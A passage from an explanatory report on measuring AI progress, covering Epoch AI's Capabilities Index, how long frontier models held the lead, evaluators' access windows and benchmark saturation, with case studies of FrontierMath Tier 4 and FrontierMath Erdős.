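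Epoch fitted the line to data from before GPT-6 Astra's release, so Astra's score is a small test of it. Astra scored 166. The line, extended to the release date of 3 September 2026, gives 165.3, and Epoch's 90% prediction interval for a new record runs from 162.0 to 170.8.

Progress almost certainly sped up in 2024, but the size of the change depends on the method. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which split the record by date instead of by type of model, found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. That is a smaller increase than the one from 6 to 14 found by splitting by type of model. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with the rate almost doubling, but their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in artificial data that had none. METR's time horizon provides better evidence of a speedup because it uses task length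 instead of a mixture of benchmark scores. Epoch AI reports that it accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

### What does a gap in points mean?

On any one benchmark, a given gap in ECI points always multiplies a model's odds by the same factor, where the odds are the expected share of points the model wins divided by the share it loses. On ARC-AGI, ten more ECI points multiply the odds by about 8, whether the model starts at 100 or 140. On WeirdML, they multiply the odds by about 2.2. The scale is linear in this sense, which is why Epoch AI says that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it.

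The same gap in ECI scores can correspond to a large or tiny difference in percentage points, as the pairs of models in the table show. Ratios of ECI scores are meaningless because the zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 160 is not "twice as capable" as one at 80. A gap also doesn't measure a difference in usefulness, because ECI doesn't account for speed or price.

Ho and colleagues suggest using the gap between familiar models as a unit. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart, so Astra's 16-point lead over GPT-5 is about two-thirds of that gap. This comparison helps people who have used the older models, but it doesn't predict which new tasks the extra points will make possible. Ho and colleagues also compared capability with the logarithm of METR's time horizon and found a close fit (R² = 0.85). They acknowledge that extending this fit beyond the models they used is speculative.

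### Does one number hide several abilities?

The formula gives each model a single capability score, although models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues also found that Claude models were strong in software engineering but did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

A single capability number is justifiable because it predicts most scores well. Models that rank high on one test tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests always rank models in the same order. The correlation was 0.79 within a category such as mathematics and 0.68 between categories.

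These correlations probably overstate how similar the tests are. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between tests when the results cover a long period. Two current models may rank in a different order from one test to another. The ECI is therefore more reliable for comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 model than for choosing between two models released in the same month.

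Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further abilities with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of test scores that account for most of the variation among models. The first component gave positive weight to every listed test and accounted for about half the variation. The second gave high weight to tests of carrying out office and computer tasks, and negative weight to tests of video understanding and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. This is modest evidence for a second ability, because the second component's size was only borderline significant and the analysis had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models.

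A single dominant component could arise because models have one underlying ability, so that improving it makes them better at everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them. Benchmark data look much the same in both cases, but the ECI would be less useful if the abilities were separate, because a high score would be little help in predicting performance on kinds of task that developers had neglected. Claude's uneven profile and developers' spending on specialised training data are both weak evidence for separate abilities.

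One remedy is to give each model several capabilities and weight them differently for each test. In 2026, outside researchers built a version with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicted withheld scores better than a one-capability version. However, only 6% of their results table was filled, and repeated runs produced different sets of capabilities unless the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Few frontier models had taken the older question-answering tests, so their positions on that scale came mostly from these assumptions.

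The original dataset, which has 1,324 scores, illustrates the shortage of data. With one capability per model and two values per test, there are 255 unknowns, or about five scores per unknown. With four capabilities per model, and four weights and a difficulty per test, there are 906 unknowns, or about one and a half scores per unknown. The extra detail is real, but so far much of it depends on the researchers' assumptions.

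Highly specialised models are also hard to place on the ECI scale. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, so it could never get the four benchmark scores needed for an ECI. A language model built mainly for one field might have enough scores but still get a low ECI. Epoch's indexes for single fields partly solve this. The mathematics index draws on data that overlaps with the general index, but the cybersecurity index adds many tests from outside the general one and can include models that have no general ECI. A single-field index needs at least two benchmarks, and with so few it can still be noisy.

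### What the index inherits from its tests

Developers can train their models for the tests that enter the index, which would raise a model's ECI without a matching gain in other work. Epoch acknowledges this problem and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates the gap between open-weight and closed models. Developers can also publish only their best results. Epoch partly addresses this by running some tests itself and collecting other results from independent leaderboards. Both report results whether or not they favor the developer, but independent testing doesn't correct for models having been trained for the tests.

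Errors in the tests can also lower a model's estimated capability, because the formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If a test had ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope but a tenth of its answer keys were wrong, a flawless model would score 90%, which corresponds to a capability of only about 156 under the formula. The harder tests in the index can correct this only if they have fewer errors.

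The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues think their selection leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. They used one overall score per benchmark instead of answers to individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would almost double its weight without adding any new answers.

### Why do old scores change?

Epoch estimates all the values together, so a new result for one model can change a test's estimated difficulty and with it the ECI of every model that took the test. New benchmarks are especially likely to cause such changes, because when almost every model scores near zero, the scores don't show how hard the test is. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The estimate improves as stronger models take the test.

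The table compares Epoch's September 2026 dataset with an older one that covers models up to September 2025. It includes only models with a single entry in the older dataset, because Epoch scored different reasoning settings separately at that time.

| Model | ECI in the older data | ECI in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 |
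| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 |

Three of the models moved by about a point or less, which hardly matters in a comparison across years. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose by nearly six points, or about five months of frontier progress. Its old score is outside its new 90% interval of 137.4 to 142.4. New test results for Kimi K2 are the most likely cause, since models affected only through the shared fit should have moved less.

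Refitting uses the best current evidence about every model and avoids preserving old mistakes, but a score copied from a 2025 paper can't safely be compared with one downloaded in late 2026. A study should take both scores from the same download and record the download date. Epoch has also said that it may revisit the two anchor values, which would change every number on the scale.

### How do Arena and Artificial Analysis differ?

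Arena's ratings, which rest on people's votes between two models' answers, follow a formula much like the ECI's:

expected share of votes for A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above another on Arena should win about 64% of votes between them, and one rated 10 points above only about 51%. Arena compares models with each other instead of scoring them on a fixed test, so it doesn't need a new set of questions whenever models improve. Its ratings are good evidence of what its users like, but weaker evidence of what a model can do at the limit of its ability. A voter may choose a clear, confident answer over a more accurate one, and few voters can check a solution to a research problem.

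Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of test scores, using weights it chooses. It runs the tests under standard conditions, which makes comparisons within one edition cleaner than in the ECI, where scores come from many sources. In v4.3 of its Intelligence Index, tests with private questions or answers made up 45% of the weight, which made the index harder to train for.

A weighted average cannot correct for a change of tests. For v4.3, Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder version 4.0, which counts for 10% of the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% on the new version. A model that scored 80% on the old version and 59% on the new one would lose about two index points from that replacement alone. Such replacements lowered Astra's index score from 61 to 53 in September, although the model had not changed. The ECI would assign a harder test a higher difficulty,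 so the drop in raw scores would not by itself lower any model's capability estimate.

The index has since changed again, and Artificial Analysis describes version 5.0.1 as nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. One of them, AA-Briefcase, tests models on long office projects and produces chess-style ratings, so the company subtracts 500 from each rating and divides the result by 2,000 to fit it into the average. The company freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so that models added later don't change it.

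Comparing scores from different editions of an index can hide most of a year's progress. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, GPT-5.2 led v4.0 with a score of 51, two points below Astra's score on v4.3. On the ECI, GPT-5.2 has 153 and Astra has 166, a 13-point gap that equals about eleven months of progress at the current rate.

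## How often do frontier models appear, and how long do they lead?

GPT-4 had the highest ECI of any model for almost a year, longer than any model since. Epoch AI counts 352 days, from GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead was about seven weeks.

Epoch builds this series by putting models in order of release and keeping each one that scored higher than every earlier model. A lead lasts from one such model's release until the next one's. The table repeats the count with scores Epoch downloaded on 1 September 2026.

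| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.2 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.5 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.6 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.0 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 104 |
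| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 16 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 49 |
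| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 84 by 1 September |

The 16 completed leads after GPT-4's lasted a median of 48 days, which agrees with Epoch's figure. Epoch counts o1's lead as 98 days instead of 104, apparently because it dates Gemini 2.5 Pro six days earlier.

### How solid is the seven-week figure?

Epoch counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5 by the same margin, which is well within the uncertainty of the scores. Requiring a margin of at least one point would remove four of the 17 changes. GPT-5's lead would grow from 61 days to 103, but the median lead would rise only to about seven and a half weeks. The median is more reliable than the length of any particular lead.

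The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* took the short leads as a sign of much fiercer competition, which is only partly right because OpenAI replaced its own model in eight of the 17 changes. OpenAI had the leading model for about 80% of the time between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, including a stretch of 216 days in 2025. Researchers who need the best model from a particular company may therefore face a different schedule from those who need the best model overall.

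The series also applies today's scores to old release dates, so a refit of the index can change which model led and for how long. In June 2026 Epoch scored Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160, as ProPakistani reported. Epoch's tenure analysis, published in early July, had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points and still in the lead. By September Fable 5 was ahead again, by 0.8 points. If Fable 5 had scored slightly lower, GPT-5.5 Pro would have led from April until the beginning of September. That lead of more than 130 days would have been the longest since GPT-4's.

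Some models can't enter the series because Epoch's public index has no scores for models released before 2023 or for newer ones with too few benchmark results. Epoch's table lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without a score, so that version could not take the lead however capable it was.

### The leaders since September

Fable 5 lost its lead in the first days of September, after about twelve weeks. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and on 4 September Anthropic's Fable 5.1 already led a different index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). By mid-September Astra led Epoch's index, with Fable 5.1 second.

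The next group of strong models came in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the companies' own announcements, lists eight releases in ten days:

- 9 November: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic
- 10 November: Gemini 4 Carbon from Google
- 12 November: Gemini 4 Hydrogen from Google
- 16 November: Qwen4-Max from the Chinese company Alibaba
- 17 November: GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI
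- 18 November: Gemini 4 Neon from Google

Later that month, Hong named Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on Epoch's index. Unless an October release had already passed GPT-6 Astra, it led for 67 days, until Fable 5.2 appeared, or for 75 days if only GPT-6.2 Astra beat it. Either lead would be longer than the median.

Most new models never lead. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counted 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November. Twelve of them came out in the last six weeks of that period, or two a week, compared with 0.8 a week earlier in the year. The count includes small, cheap models as well as flagships, though.

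### When does a model count as released?

Epoch's data list both a model's publication date and the release date of the version tested. For o3, these are 20 December 2024 and 16 April 2025. The table of leaders uses the April date. With the December date, o1 would have led for three days instead of more than three months, and o3 for almost six months. The April date is safer because o3's score belongs to the April version, and OpenAI may have improved the model after December. But if the December system was already as strong as the April version, the public frontier was 117 days behind what OpenAI had.

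A restricted preview can cause a similar delay. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes how partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme used the model to find and fix software bugs before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI tools contributed, although Fable 5 also came out that month. During a restricted preview, an estimate of the frontier based on public models is too low if the restricted model is stronger than all of them.

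Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only verified organisations can use it. Fable 5.2 is probably a good guide to Mythos 5.2's general ability, but tests of Fable 5.2 may understate what Mythos 5.2 can do in those two fields. OpenAI likewise offers GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, only to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

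Staged rollouts like GPT-6 Astra's usually make a smaller difference. Most users get the model slightly after the official date, while customers with early access get it before. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes companies that had already tested the model on legal and trading work. Even a full launch may not cover every product. GPT-6.2 Astra became available to outside developers and in two of OpenAI's work products, but not in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) adds that business and university users had to wait for an administrator to switch it on.

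A difference of a few days in release dates can still decide which model led. PYMNTS reported that Fable 5.2 had moved past Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, yet Carbon became generally available a day after Fable 5.2. Google had previewed Carbon to cyber defenders in late October, so it may have led for a week or two from that preview, but it never led as a generally available model.

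Companies also use models internally before releasing them. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the then-unreleased Astra, so the company had the model at least 27 days before launch. At the current rate of progress, 27 days correspond to about one ECI point. The gap can be larger when a company never releases a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and outsiders cannot place it on the index. If it was stronger than GPT-6 Astra, the public frontier was lower than the true frontier until another company or a later OpenAI model caught up.

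### Did the pauses of August and September slow releases?

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced a several-week pause in its riskier training environments. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after safety tests.

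Judging by release dates, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra had at most a small effect on the pace of releases. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship releases were 56, 28, 49, 77 and 56 days apart. GPT-6.2 Astra followed after 75 days, near the top of that range. An October release of GPT-6.1 Astra would have split this gap in two, so the cancellation probably slowed OpenAI's releases. Across the four large American companies, however, releases became more frequent.

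It is too early to rule out a larger effect. A pause in training delays models due weeks or months later, and some of those may have been due after late November. GPT-6.2 Astra's training data end on 18 May 2026, so much of its training may have happened before the pauses began. The dates also don't show how strong the November models would have been without the pauses.

### How quickly does an evaluation go out of date?

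At 14 ECI points a year, a six-month delay puts a model about 7 points further behind the frontier. With a new leader every seven weeks, those six months would include three or four changes of leader, but the actual number in the table of leaders ranges from none, during GPT-4's long lead, to five.

The size of the gap in points matters more than how often the lead changes. The frontier rises about 2 points in seven weeks on average, so a model that has just lost first place is usually still close to the best. By six months, the gap is about as large as the full width of the 90% interval for a recent leader such as Fable 5, so measurement error is unlikely to explain it.

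These delays mattered much less in GPT-4's time. A team that tested GPT-4 in March 2023 and published eleven months later was still reporting on the leading public model. At the 2026 rate, the frontier would advance almost 13 points in eleven months, and the leader would change about seven times.

### How much time do outside testers get?

Independent evaluators often try to finish before a model's release, when their findings can still affect it. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model that accepts a limited number of requests, so they soon reach the limit and can't run large evaluations before release.

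Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because the arrangement is voluntary. Companies choose whether to give testers access, he said, so "you have to stay on their good side." This could also make testers reluctant to complain in public. Axios published no figures on how often the short windows occur, so its reporting is good evidence that they exist but not of how common they are.

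Building harder tests adds to evaluators' work and can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said his company had been asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. His team would have to compete with governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone had tested a model.

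Some tests also take longer than the access windows. In MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with METR, models rebuild real programs from scratch and can work for weeks at a time. A tester with a few days of access would have to shorten such a test or wait until after release, and a stronger model may appear before the results do. Backlogs could also build up. A team that tested one model at a time, at two weeks each, would have needed 16 weeks for the eight November releases on TecAdmin's list.

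Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should begin during training, because a dangerous model could already cause harm inside the company developing it. Starting then would also give testers more time. But the company might change the model before release, so testers would still need to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

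## When is a benchmark saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the strongest models and the best scores are close to the highest the test seems to allow. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, meets both conditions. In the paper's data, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five problems, so the scores are little help in choosing among them, and even a much stronger model could hardly score higher.

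### Stagnation and human level

If the top models cluster well below the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnated rather than saturated. Like a saturated benchmark, it can't rank the current models, but a better model may still score well above them. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that ended after a breakthrough in how models work.

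It is hard to tell stagnation from saturation as it happens, because nobody knows a benchmark's true ceiling. Epoch AI tried to estimate the ceiling for FrontierMath in October 2025. According to its *AI in math*, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and less than 70% were within their reach. More attempts added little. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. But this limit applied to that month's models, and flaws in the test probably caused some of it. Epoch later fixed or removed 42% of the problems because of errors.

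Saturation also differs from reaching human level. If human experts average 70% on a test and the five best models score between 78% and 93%, all five have passed the experts, but their scores are still far enough apart to rank them. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition for this reason, and because many benchmarks have no reliable human score.

### An index of saturation

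To measure how tightly the top models cluster, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the gap

standard error = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores as fractions, and n is the number of questions. S is 1 when the two models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. The study divides by √n in the standard error, instead of the usual n, so that large tests do not dominate the results. A test with 400 questions therefore counts as if it had 20.

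Suppose the best model scores 92% on 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. The standard error is √[(0.0736 + 0.1056) / 20] ≈ 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points. The gap is 4 points, so R ≈ 0.42 and S ≈ 0.84. On the study's scale, saturation is "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9, so this test's saturation is high. With the usual formula, the standard error would be 2.1 points and S would be about 0.03, which is low on the same scale.

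The same choice changes the category of all five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as worked examples. The last column of the table shows S recalculated with the usual formula.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | S in the study | S with the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
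| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

Both versions give misleading results for some benchmarks. The usual formula puts MATH-500 in the "low" category, although only five problems separate its top models. The study's version makes an 11.4-point gap on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam look uncertain, because R is 1.23, below the study's threshold of 1.96 for treating two models as different.

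Both formulas also assume that the two models answered separate sets of questions. Because the models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones, the real uncertainty in the gap is usually smaller than the formulas give. The index is more useful for comparing benchmarks of similar size than for deciding whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

The index also measures only how closely the top models' scores cluster. Akhtar and colleagues take the best score so far as their estimate of the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling whatever it scored. LiveBench has the highest S in the table, but its top models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation. A reader needs the scores as well as S to tell whether a test leaves room for higher scores.

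### Do some designs last longer?

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. They started with 61 reports by major developers, published between January 2022 and November 2025, which used 190 benchmarks. They kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring, public documentation and usable leaderboards. They added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, size, languages and authors, and a second person reviewed every entry.

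The study found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 with very high saturation. So on almost half of these tests, its index could barely separate the top five models. The 29 include stagnated benchmarks, and the count would probably be lower with the usual standard error, which reduces S for every test.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% had high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. Age had a more consistent effect in a regression that considered all the properties together, so it probably matters. The study looked at each benchmark only once, so it can't show how long any of them took to saturate.

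Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the formula for S includes the number of questions, so a larger test gets a lower S for the same scores. The advice to use larger tests is sound even without the survey, because more questions make small differences easier to detect.

The study found no sign that private test questions prevent saturation, but it included very few private tests (four by one count in the paper, eight by another), so it could easily have missed a real effect. Private questions are meant to keep models from memorising the answers, which makes a high score better evidence of ability, but they can't stop a test from becoming too easy once models have that ability.

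The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with a fixed choice of answers. This comparison is more informative because the groups were larger and similar in age. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to take longer to saturate than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which could explain the difference. Age could also explain why the 40 benchmarks with documented flaws were more saturated than the 20 without.

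Tests written by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The paper gives two examples of expert-designed tests that had not saturated: ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. This is out of date for ARC-AGI-1, as OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 lists five models scoring between 97.5% and 98.5%. If those scores come from 100 puzzles, S is about 0.97, and it would still be high with the usual formula. Expert design may have delayed saturation on ARC-AGI-1, but it didn't prevent it.

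### Lifespans

Researchers noticed this pattern well before the current models. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision. A large fraction quickly approached saturation, while many others never came into wide use. Progress often came in sudden, unforeseen bursts. The paper does not define saturation numerically, so its results can't be compared directly with the 29 of 60.

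*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) claims that benchmark lifetimes have shrunk from years to months. The recent record supports a milder claim, closer to Epoch's estimate of one to three years. The table uses the scores from OpenAI's September 2026 announcement.

| Benchmark | Published | Top scores in September 2026 | State at that time | Caution in comparing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
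| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 97.5% to 98.5% (five models) | Saturated after almost seven years | OpenAI lists each model's best score at any reasoning setting, while an older result may come from only one |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 89.2% to 95.0% (five models) | Nearly saturated after a year and a half | Different puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, so the two sets of scores don't form one series |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 57.2% to 65.0% (four models) | Not saturated after more than a year and a half | The models used tools, so these scores can't be compared with results without tools |
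| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 73.2% to 97.6% (five models) | One model near the ceiling after 14 months | Epoch corrected the problems in June 2026 |

ARC-AGI-1 separated leading models well for only about eleven of the months in those years, by an estimate from the logistic curve behind the ECI, so it is less of an exception than it looks. On that curve, a model with an ECI of about 139 to 152 should score between 20% and 80% on the benchmark. The frontier entered that range with o1 in December 2024 and left it with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

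A test with a flatter curve stays useful longer. At the current rate of progress, frontier models would take about two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML. Test designers can aim to keep a test useful for a similar time by including both easier and much harder tasks.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, to FrontierMath. *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that these problems can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch published two as examples and tested models on the other 48. Fourteen months later, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had saturated the test.

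| Date | Model | Score | Problems and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | 48 original problems |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 48 original problems |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 48 original problems, with ten times the earlier token limit; three failed runs counted as wrong |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 48 original problems, run by hand on the ChatGPT website |
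| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 48 original problems |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected set, as reported by OpenAI |

Even the first five scores are not strictly comparable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch raised the token limit in November 2025 because models were increasingly reaching it, but reran only some of the recent models. In January 2026 it also found that one problem had been graded incorrectly and another contained an error. Five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had already given the right answer to the misgraded problem. On a test of 48 problems, each fault can change a model's score by about two points.

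The jump from 38% to 97.6% needs more caution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected twelve of the 50 problems and removed another seven, leaving 43, of which 41 are private. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was 18 correct answers out of 48. If all 18 problems stayed in the set, the removals would have raised its score to 18 out of 41, or 44%, without any new solutions. If it had also solved all twelve corrected problems but lost credit because of the errors, its score would have been 73%. In that extreme case, the changes to the problem set would account for more than half of the jump.

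Still, models did improve in those months. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that, when GPT-5.2 Pro set its record, all models to date had solved 17 of the 48 problems (35%) between them. Two months later, GPT-5.4 Pro alone scored higher than that. Astra was well ahead of other current models on the corrected set, where Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%.

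OpenAI's advance access to some FrontierMath problems is unlikely to explain Astra's score. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Training on the problems it could see would more likely have produced the opposite pattern, though Epoch found that the difference was not statistically significant. Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems left after the correction. At least 13 of those 41 must be problems that OpenAI couldn't see, so Astra solved nearly all of the withheld problems too.

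Whether Tier 4 is saturated depends on the definition. Astra has almost no room left to improve on it, which seems to be what OpenAI means by saturated. But the scores of the five models in OpenAI's table span 24 points, and Akhtar and colleagues' index gives S ≈ 0.18, in the "low" category. In September 2026 the test could still show that Astra was stronger than Opus 5 at this kind of mathematics, but not how much stronger a later model was than Astra.

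### Tests with room left

Low starting scores give a benchmark more time. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test, and considers a test already dead if the best model starts at 80%. According to the paper, Ofir Press, who created the software benchmark SWE-bench, suggests questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. Tier 4 started within the recommended 0.1% to 10% range but lasted little more than a year.

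Epoch's newest mathematics test starts even lower. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were still open. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that earlier AI solutions to open problems were impressive demonstrations but not a systematic test. In the new test, every model gets the same problems, with $300 of computing and 72 hours per problem. It must submit a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments.

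Five models took the test in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch also ran Astra outside the official test, often with larger budgets. Astra solved three more problems in these runs, for a total of five, and each solution to those three cost more than $300. It solved none of the remaining problems in 172 attempts. A larger budget would probably raise the official score, but most of the test appears to be beyond Astra for now.

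The test is clearly not saturated, but its index S is about 0.78, which counts as high. S is high because the top five models' scores are close together, but they all lie near zero, from 3% for the first model to 0% for the fifth. In September 2026 the test therefore showed that Astra could solve a few problems that the others couldn't, but not which of the other four was best at mathematics. Tests built on Press's advice would have the same weakness until models improved.

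Such tests also give up features that made older benchmarks convenient. In May 2026 Greg Burnham of Epoch argued that new reasoning tests have to do without at least one of four things: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and problems on which human experts still beat AI. The Erdős problems are written in text and a computer checks the answers, but the attempts are long and no human had solved any of the problems.

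With automatic checking, a model may find a valid argument but fail to write it in Lean, so a low score may partly reflect the difficulty of writing Lean proofs. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Later models may also have seen published solutions in training. Epoch can correct for this by excluding problems solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

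FrontierMath Erdős was new when Epoch tested these five models, so the results show how hard it is but not how long it will take to saturate. Humanity's Last Exam is a better example of a test that has resisted saturation, with a best score of 65.0% more than a year and a half after publication. But the three Claude models in OpenAI's table are within 1.4 points of each other, and Astra is almost eight points behind the best of them. If models from other companies also score around 65%, the test will have stagnated, and someone will have to check how many of the remaining questions have correct answers.

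## What can a score near the ceiling still show?

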